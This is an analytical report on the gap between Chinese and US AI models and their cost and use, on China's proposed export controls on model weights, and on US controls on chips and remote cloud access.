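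Agent Arena ranks models by how real users react when a model works on their tasks. ITHome reports that K3.1 Pro came 13th overall and first among open-weight models, based on data from more than 17,500 sessions. Developers cannot prepare for users' tasks as easily as for a public benchmark, so this result is useful evidence that the improvement over K3 is real. It also suggests that K3.1 Pro is still some way behind the best closed models.

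### Price and unreleased models

Most comparisons test each model at the setting that uses the most computing power for reasoning, which shows the best closed models at their strongest. At its highest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the revised index and costs $10.04 per task. At its lowest, it costs $0.98 per task and scores 35, which is below K3.1 Pro's best score. For a customer with a limited budget, the gap between closed and open-weight models may be smaller than the headline scores suggest.

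However, Chinese models are not always much cheaper than US ones. In July, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a test task at $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US model in ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

Size affects the cost of running a private copy. In August, Willison noted that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 scored 52 on the index then in use, one point less than GLM-5.2 and the latest V4 Pro. If that result holds up on hidden tests, a model that needs only a desktop computer is nearly as good as some that need a server full of AI chips. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

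Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low because it leaves out models that US companies have not released. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, according to scaling01. Unreleased models matter to a government that wants to know which country's companies are ahead, though not to someone choosing between products. Chinese companies presumably have them too, but scaling01 thinks US companies spend longer on safety testing, which could add about a month to the true gap.

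For models released up to July 2026, a reasonable range for the gap is four to eight months. The lower estimates depend on an index that Artificial Analysis has since made much harder to prepare for. None of the estimates in months covers K3.1 Pro, whose results on the revised index are too uneven to assume it has closed the gap.

### Is the gap growing?

Whether the gap is growing also depends on the tests. CAISI's chart shows US models pulling further ahead, while The Decoder notes that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed about the same up to May. Epoch's average gap rose slightly, from three months for January 2023 through October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Trend projections differ even more. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake US ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would never catch up on Epoch's index.

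Analysts disagree even about how large the gap was in the past. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, considers DeepSeek V3 the first open model to close it, because in December 2024 V3 nearly equalled OpenAI's GPT-4o on a combined score. By yaroslavvb's method, V3 was almost ten months behind, the largest lag in the series. SemiAnalysis explains that OpenAI had spent much of that period making its models cheaper and faster while developing a new kind of model that reasons at length. The first of these, o1, was already out when DeepSeek released V3 and scores almost 10 points higher than V3 on Epoch's index, so GPT-4o was no longer at the frontier when V3 nearly equalled it.

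### How many people use the models?

Chinese models spread quickly after DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. That September, CAISI said that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models around the world. But CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Both comparisons are a year old and predate the Kimi models that made Moonshot well known.

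Download counts are also a poor guide to how much people use a model. A cloud company may download a model once and run it for thousands of customers, while a hobbyist may download one and never use it. Automated systems can download the same file repeatedly. Download counts favour small models such as gpt-oss over Kimi K2 Thinking, which few people could run themselves because it has about a trillion parameters. Hugging Face's counts omit downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

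Some people use Chinese models without knowing it. Cursor, a US company that makes a popular programming tool, built its own coding model on top of a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Decoder. Researchers can count the modified versions, or derivatives, uploaded to Hugging Face, but companies like Cursor do not have to upload theirs. An abandoned experiment also counts the same as a model with a million users.

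The share of tokens that a model processes is closer to a measure of actual use. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many different models, can calculate this share for its own traffic. Its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are probably more willing than most to try a cheap Chinese one. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as well as anyone who runs a model on their own machines. The first omission raises the Chinese models' share and the second lowers it, so OpenRouter's figure could be too high or too low for the market as a whole.

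Surveys of start-ups can reach companies that run their own copies of a model, but the results depend heavily on which companies are surveyed. Even if most start-ups that use open-weight models choose Chinese ones, they may be a small share of all start-ups, because many use only closed models. A company that tried Qwen once would also count the same as one that depends on it every day.

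## What would China's proposed export controls on AI models restrict?

China's draft controls would require a developer to get an export licence before sending the weights of its largest or highest-ranked models abroad. Selling access to the same models over the internet would not require a licence, and MOFCOM has promised to grant licences for publishing weights almost automatically. The controls were still a draft in early December 2026, but companies already have to register many of the exports it covers.

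### The catalogue and its new entries

MOFCOM and the science ministry keep a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. They first published it in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and last year, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the catalogue is based on China's foreign trade law and is separate from its controls on dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses.

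The catalogue has covered some AI since August 2020, when the ministries added interactive AI interfaces and technology for personalised recommendations, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. The first Trump administration had just threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the US business. The new entries meant that a sale including the app's recommendation technology would need Beijing's permission. More recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk.

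Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies to China's export controls, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. It would prohibit exports of 6 of the AI technologies and restrict exports of the other 17, which would require a licence. The table groups the AI technologies using Akin's list.

| Field | Export prohibited | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" and offered as a service | Core technology of models that meet any of three thresholds; models trained on "important data" |
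| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set performance levels |
| Cybersecurity | AI that writes and mutates malicious code able to attack such systems | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | None | Design of certain AI and memory chips; technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |
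| Information processing | Detection of AI-generated media, for the security of cross-border data | Other detection systems, hiding data in images and video, voice recognition, translation of Chinese and minority languages |

### What is already in force

The proposed bans and licence requirements have no legal effect yet. MOFCOM took comments until 15 November and does not appear to have issued a final catalogue since. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), both posted in the first days of December, still describe a proposal. This is weak evidence, because both read as if they were written before comments closed.

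Past revisions suggest a longer wait. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that the ministries published one draft in January 2025 and finalized it that July. The revision before that took about a year, from late 2022 to December 2023. Officials narrowed or clarified several of its entries on new technologies in response to industry comments, according to the law firm Han Kun's *因时而变* (2024). If MOFCOM keeps to this pace, the AI rules will become final between spring and autumn 2027. They may also be looser than the draft.

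The registration duty took effect on 16 October, the day of the announcement, and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It applies to all 40 technologies and to exports already under way. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets ownership or control of it pass to a foreign party. MOFCOM can add other cases. The company must give details of the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

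Registering an export is different from getting a licence for it. In a Q&A that ITHome reprinted, MOFCOM said it wanted to gauge demand for such exports and guard against risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration requirement, and thinks officials are collecting data to help them decide what to license.

Publishing a model's weights is not among the listed cases, and Akin considers the scope of the duty unsettled. But a developer that publishes weights normally attaches a licence that lets people anywhere use them, which looks like licensing technology for use abroad. The registration form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-source releases.

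### Three thresholds for large models

For large models, MOFCOM would restrict the "core technology". This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, the model's design, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. The licence requirement would apply to any model that meets one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train it.
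- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten when the developer exports it.

The first threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI. No Chinese model seems close to it. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a tenth of the threshold.

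Kimi K3 shows why MOFCOM would need a second measure. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, so by the usual rule of thumb for training compute, the number of training tokens *D* needed to reach the threshold is given by

6 × (104 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × *D* = 10<sup>26</sup>.

That works out to about 160 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, K3 would have trained on only about 32 trillion. The rule of thumb leaves out some of the computing power used for reinforcement learning, but Moonshot would have needed an enormous amount of it to account for a fivefold difference.

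However, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, 40% above the second threshold. If it used all of them for every token, training it on about 6 trillion tokens would also reach the first threshold. Chinese developers build mixture-of-experts models partly because they are short of computing power, so a limit on training compute alone would not cover their best models.

ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than 2 trillion parameters: K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion, is below the limit. A developer could stop at 1.9 trillion to stay under it, but might lose some performance. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

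The top-ten condition is much less precise. The draft refers to leading Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industry platforms but doesn't name any. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, the number of requests it handles worldwide, its safety or its training efficiency. For example, K3.1 Pro came 13th on Agent Arena but scored highest of any model on Artificial Analysis' test of command-line tasks.

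The choice of ranking could also change the result for V4 Pro, which is below both numerical limits. HK01's *最新AI評測出爐* reported that the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE placed V4 Pro and two other Chinese models around fifth in the world in mid-2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* found that even the best Chinese model was behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on Artificial Analysis' index. Each of those companies sells several models, so together they could fill most of a top ten.

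Since the ranking applies on the day of export, a developer whose model is below the other two limits could wait to export it until newer models push it out of the top ten. MOFCOM has also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Officials would still have considerable discretion over which smaller models need a licence.

### Models trained on sensitive data

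Two other entries apply to models of any size, depending on their training data. Chinese regulators define "important data" broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. "Core data" is a more sensitive class. MOFCOM would ban exports of models trained on core data and offered as a service, and require a licence for those trained on important data.

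According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), these rules can apply even if the original data stays in China. A company that trained a model on important data and sent only the weights to a foreign customer would still have to check whether it needed a licence.

There are two exceptions for important data. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and has not substantially improved the model's ability to help develop core technologies in the field concerned. The developer must also have taken the necessary security measures, and the model must not reproduce the data in its answers.

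If officials count the share in tokens, a developer training on 32 trillion tokens could include up to 32 billion tokens of important data. That is a lot of text, so the condition about core technologies may matter more in practice. But that condition may be hard to prove, because developers can rarely trace a model's ability to a particular part of its training data.

The Straits Times describes the draft as covering models that both were trained on important data and have 2 trillion parameters. The law firms treat these as separate grounds for control, which makes the draft considerably broader. Under their reading, a model that qualifies for one of the data exceptions could still need a licence because of its size.

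### Taking a model abroad by four routes

According to MOFCOM, the controls depend mainly on whether restricted technology leaves China. Kimi K3's published weights would be exempt, because the AI entries exclude technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. The table therefore assumes a new Moonshot model that is the same size as K3, was not trained on core data and has not yet been published. It also assumes that the final rules match the draft.

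| Route | What leaves China | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Selling API access from servers in China | The model's answers | No export licence |
| Publishing the weights | A copy for anyone who wants it | Licence, with automatic approval proposed |
| Giving the weights to a foreign cloud company | A copy for that company | Licence |
| Running the model on Moonshot's own servers abroad | A copy that Moonshot keeps | Licence, with automatic approval possible |

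The first route does not affect most of Moonshot's existing business. MOFCOM's exclusion also covers websites, apps and "lightweight" versions that run on a user's device, though Greenberg Traurig's *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that nobody has defined "lightweight". The exclusion applies to restricted models, but MOFCOM has not extended it to models trained on core data, so a company may not be able to sell API access to those models abroad.

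Greenberg Traurig explains that publishing the weights would need a licence because a first release is not "already public". MOFCOM says the automatic procedure would essentially let a company export as soon as it files the paperwork, but the ministry has not yet explained who would qualify or how the procedure would work. If it works as promised, it would barely delay publication. It would still give officials notice of each major release, and they could later make the procedure less automatic without adding anything to the catalogue.

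Offering the model through a foreign cloud company would be the hardest route if Moonshot wants to keep the weights private, because the company would receive a complete copy of a restricted model and MOFCOM has not proposed automatic approval for that. Publishing the weights first would be easier under the draft, since the cloud company could then download them like anyone else. Moonshot would probably still need a licence to supply unpublished software that made the model run faster.

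Moonshot would be exporting a model if it put the weights on its own servers abroad, even if no other company could see them. MOFCOM might approve such exports automatically because it considers the risks relatively controllable. Its statement refers to a developer's "own" cloud and to computing centres that Chinese companies build and operate themselves. It is unclear whether a developer that rents machines in someone else's data centre, as many Chinese companies do, would qualify for automatic approval.

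### The first registrations

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week of the announcement. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that both had also completed the procedures for open-sourcing models and authorising their use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval, but the account described a completed registration.

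MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to a Reuters report in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the state media account did not identify the models or the destinations. So the registrations show that the procedure can be quick, but not how officials would treat a model as large as K3.

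Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which also has 2.8 trillion parameters, is better evidence of whether the registration duty restricts large models. Moonshot published it on 4 November, when the duty was already in force, so the duty did not prevent a Chinese company from publishing a model well above the proposed size limit. The state media report predates the release and therefore cannot show whether Moonshot registered.

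According to ChinaTalk, anything already public when the rules become final would be exempt from the licence requirement, so companies have a reason to publish such models soon. That incentive is weaker for developers that trust the promise of automatic approval, because a company that expects approval on the day it files has little reason to rush out an unfinished model. Fear of a change of policy might still lead some to publish sooner, and Beijing could not undo those releases.

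### Manus and the sale of companies

A foreign buyer can also acquire AI technology by buying the company that owns it. In December 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore. After reviews by MOFCOM and China's planning agency, the authorities ordered Meta in April 2026 to undo the purchase. They then tightened the rules for similar deals in June and began investigating whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export controls, according to HK01's *中美角力｜AI成新戰場*.

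Beijing used its power to review investments against the Manus deal. The proposed rules would let it also use export controls against such deals, because a company must already register when ownership or control of a listed technology in China passes to a foreign party. ChinaTalk expects these deals to need a licence once the catalogue is final, and believes a company could not avoid this by moving its legal home to another country.

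The new basis would cover an agent company only if its technology met the thresholds in the catalogue, and the authorities have not said whether Manus's would. According to Greenberg Traurig, a minority investment alone would not be covered if control stayed the same. The announcement does not specify how the new basis would apply to variable interest entities, in which foreign investors hold contracts with a Chinese company instead of owning it directly. Many Chinese technology companies have raised money abroad this way.

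### What is Beijing trying to protect?

MOFCOM was considering wider restrictions in mid-2026. Over about a month, it met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a July Reuters report in World Journal, *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*. The discussions covered closed models and some open-weight ones, and officials thought the limits might apply only to future models. They also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

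The October draft is milder, at least for users abroad. It would not restrict API access and would make publication easy. Companies probably had some influence on this. Two lawyers quoted in UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* compared the draft with a version from a few months earlier and said it reflected several of the companies' concerns. Their comments came through state media, which had an interest in showing that the ministry had listened.

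MOFCOM gives security as its main reason for the proposed controls. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson warns that non-state actors or malicious entities could acquire AI that writes malicious code for attacks on infrastructure, defence and government systems. According to World Journal, officials also worried that the US might use Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find software vulnerabilities, against China.

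Security concerns explain the bans on attack tools and on models trained on core data, but they don't explain the rules on large models well. If MOFCOM mainly feared misuse of these models, it would have more reason to worry about publication, which gives anyone a copy, than about a contract with one known cloud company. Yet it proposes automatic approval for publication but not for the contract. It is unclear whether the ban on malicious-code technology could cover a general-purpose model that is very good at writing attack code. If it could, the automatic procedure would not be available and the developer could not publish the model.

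The large-model rules fit better with the aim of protecting know-how. The draft would require a licence to send abroad the code and training methods that most developers hold back when they publish weights. The entries on chip design and computing clusters also cover knowledge that competitors could use to build their own systems. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* blames US investment rules for pushing Chinese start-ups to leave, and describes an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its staff and technology to the US. Registering changes of ownership would help officials spot such moves.

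These two motives overlap in Chinese policy. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security. The difference still matters to developers, because a government worried about protecting know-how can tolerate open weights for much longer than one worried about misuse.

Some commentators see the controls as a bargaining tool. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* argues that China used to fear being cut off from foreign technology but now has leverage of its own against US chip controls. Other measures from the same month support this view. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) describes controls on tunnel-boring machines that would hit India hardest, because India is building heavily along its disputed border with China. MOFCOM denies that the changes to the technology catalogue target any country.

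China has less leverage with AI models than with tunnelling machines. It cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, and customers who lose access to its next model can buy a better one from a US company, usually at a higher price. Threatening to withhold models would work best on countries and businesses that depend on cheap models they can run themselves. MOFCOM has also promised extra help with exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted. Officials could also reward friendly countries by approving licences for them faster than for others, but a licence to publish weights openly would make them available to every country. To use its models as leverage, Beijing would have to stop some companies from publishing them.

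## How do US controls on chips and cloud computing affect Chinese models?

US controls make it slower and more expensive for Chinese companies to develop new models and serve large numbers of users. They don't affect models that are already public. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid much of the effect by renting chips abroad. The remote access rule now requires licences for the largest of these rentals, and Moonshot has reportedly given up one deal. The rule's long-term effect depends on enforcement, which has been slow, and on how soon Huawei can supply enough chips for training.

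### Why developers need so many chips

In the final training run, thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so a developer needs them in one place or joined by very fast links. Slower chips can do the same job, but the developer needs more of them, and more electricity and networking equipment.

Developers also need chips for experiments. They test designs and training data on smaller models first, because a mistake in the final run could waste months. A company that is short of chips can test fewer ideas at once and takes longer to find good ones. Reinforcement learning adds to the demand for chips because the model has to attempt huge numbers of tasks before any customer uses it.

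Serving customers can take more computing power than training did. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with six for training, because the model makes a prediction without adjusting its weights. If a model uses *N* parameters per token and trained on *D* tokens, the number of tokens *T* at which use catches up with training is given by

2 × *N* × *T* = 6 × *N* × *D*, so *T* = 3*D*.

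If Kimi K3 trained on 32 trillion tokens, its users would match the arithmetic of the training run after about 96 trillion.

To generate each token, a chip has to read the weights in use from its memory, so a chip that calculates quickly can still produce text slowly if its memory is slow. US export rules therefore limit memory speed as well as calculation speed.

### The controls since 2022

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a slightly modified H100, for nearly seven months before the US blocked it, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. DeepSeek said it had trained a model on about 2,000 H800s, according to *Closing the Loopholes* (Yuan, 2025). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the original rules, and in December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory,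 the fast memory attached to AI chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Since January 2026, US companies have been able to sell some advanced chips to China again. According to the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 are too powerful to qualify. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the US government also takes 25% of the revenue through a tariff. Sales to China are capped at half the US volume, which could still be a large number. *New AI Chip Export Policy*, a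 critique from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate that Nvidia sold around two million H200s in the US, which would allow about one million into China. It is unclear how many have arrived.

### How the remote access rule works

Chinese companies have often rented chips they could not buy. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* traced one such deal. Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, sold 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Inspur, a Chinese company on a US blacklist, owns a third of Aivres' parent. Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres helped it find a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had broken US law.

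The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that big cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of the computing capacity for five to seven years.

Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in total. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

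According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts computing power that a data centre rents to a non-Chinese customer who trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Using a foreign partner therefore does not necessarily get a Chinese company around the controls.

The rule applies to data centre operators as well as chip sellers. If an operator in Malaysia already has the chips and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" that needs a licence.

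The main exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content. A company like ByteDance could probably rent chips to choose which videos to show people if the supplier reported the arrangement to BIS. It could not use the exemption for a system that also generated videos.

Chip sellers must find out how a data centre checks its own customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. Even when no licence is needed, the seller must warn the buyer that a later change of use could require one (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

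Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The deadline is short for contracts that may have years left to run, but BIS decides case by case and could let some of them continue.

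BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month on what it shipped and to whom (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Microsoft can thus equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one even if it has no Chinese customers.

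### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

of these chips, so 758 H100s are just enough to exceed it. Some calculations use a TPP of 15,824, which raises the number to 759. The table uses figures from The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

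| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Below the 21,000 TPP limit for sales to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | No |

The Jakarta data centre that serves INF Tech has 32 racks of 72 chips. At 36,000 TPP each, these 2,304 chips total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

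How much could a Chinese developer do without exceeding the threshold? Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> eight-bit operations per second. Chips rarely reach their peak speed during training. If they averaged a third of it, Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek V4 Pro implies a run of

(9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>) ÷ (5 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or about seven and a half months. It would take longer if DeepSeek did part of the work in 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower. A developer could train such a model with that much computing power, but few would want to wait so long while competitors released new ones.

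Serving users is easier than training a model. Kimi K3 fits on 16 H200s, so 757 H200s could hold 47 copies. Each request needs only one copy, so Moonshot could spread its customers across several unconnected data centres. Splitting a training run among sites would not avoid the threshold, because BIS counts sites that work together as one system, even if their only links are digital. The limit also applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so each would have less computing power available if several used the same data centre.

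### The first cancelled deals

Moonshot has dropped a $150 million contract to rent B300 chips in Indonesia, according to a report by The Information cited in The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). The cluster was due to start operating as early as 2027 and would almost certainly have exceeded the threshold. To stay below it, Moonshot would have had to rent no more than 222 chips, at over $670,000 each, whereas Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip to buy its Blackwells outright.

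Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, when 15% is typical, so it evidently wanted the chips badly. Losing them could slow its next model, but the report does not establish how much other computing power the company has.

US officials have also intervened in individual deals. Oracle reportedly cancelled a five-year, $7 billion contract with Tencent after they raised concerns, according to DQ Channels' *Oracle and Tencent AI chip deal cancelled amid geopolitical Pressure*. The contract could have given Tencent up to 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia. This kind of pressure probably works better on Oracle, a US company that depends on Washington's goodwill, than it would on a small foreign cloud provider.

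### Does BIS have the authority?

The rule reverses BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend US export law to technology that foreigners use through the cloud. The House passed one version in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and another in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Neither has become law. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

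The law firm WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The firm infers from BIS's support for the bill that officials thought they needed a new law.

BIS has a stronger argument when someone ships a new chip, because the chip is a physical product that crosses a border and governments often base export decisions on what the buyer will do with a product. It is harder to call something an export when a Malaysian company signs up a Chinese customer to use chips it already owns, since the chips stay in the same building under the same owner.

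BIS also argues that some earlier rentals were illegal. Its 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the rule always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power remotely. It says companies that broke the rule under this interpretation should report themselves.

This could affect deals like the one in Jakarta if INF Tech was the main user. Yet the Carnegie Endowment described such rentals as "perfectly legal" six months before BIS announced its interpretation. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. Those claims would be hard to defend against a company that had relied on BIS's advice.

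Many companies will probably comply without waiting for a court ruling, because a data centre operator that defies BIS could lose its supply of Nvidia chips during the case, even if it eventually wins.

### Megaspeed and the record of enforcement

BIS has been slow to act even against companies it was already investigating. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that started in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

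US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month. The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful.

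BIS listed six related companies on the same day. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, and BIS left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* responds that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The listing matters for those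 chips because BIS now starts by assuming that it will refuse Megaspeed a licence, instead of considering each application case by case. McGuire's objection is stronger for weaker chips that the separate rule does not cover.

Private companies have reacted faster than the government. DayOne, which rented 18 megawatts of data centre capacity to Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit, began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was cutting ties, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. Bridge Data Centres had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February. Both operators depend on outside finance, and DayOne hopes to sell shares in the US.

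Megaspeed and the related companies were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. The US had held off listing DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Such delays may reflect political choices as much as a shortage of investigators. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the remote access rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that officials disagreed about issuing the rule. BIS still has to enforce it and decide on the licences.

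### Remaining ways to get Nvidia chips

Smuggling is still possible. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions the recent discovery of B300 chips, which the US bars from sale to China, in a data centre used by China Telecom. The new licences should make it harder to order chips through Malaysia or Singapore and send them on to China, but smugglers can move to another country.

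Outside the five countries, the 12 million TPP threshold still applies, but only to a seller who knows, or should know, about the Chinese customers. A shell company with convincing paperwork could hide those customers. BIS can add more countries to the list, and the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Governments in the region can also choose to help. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

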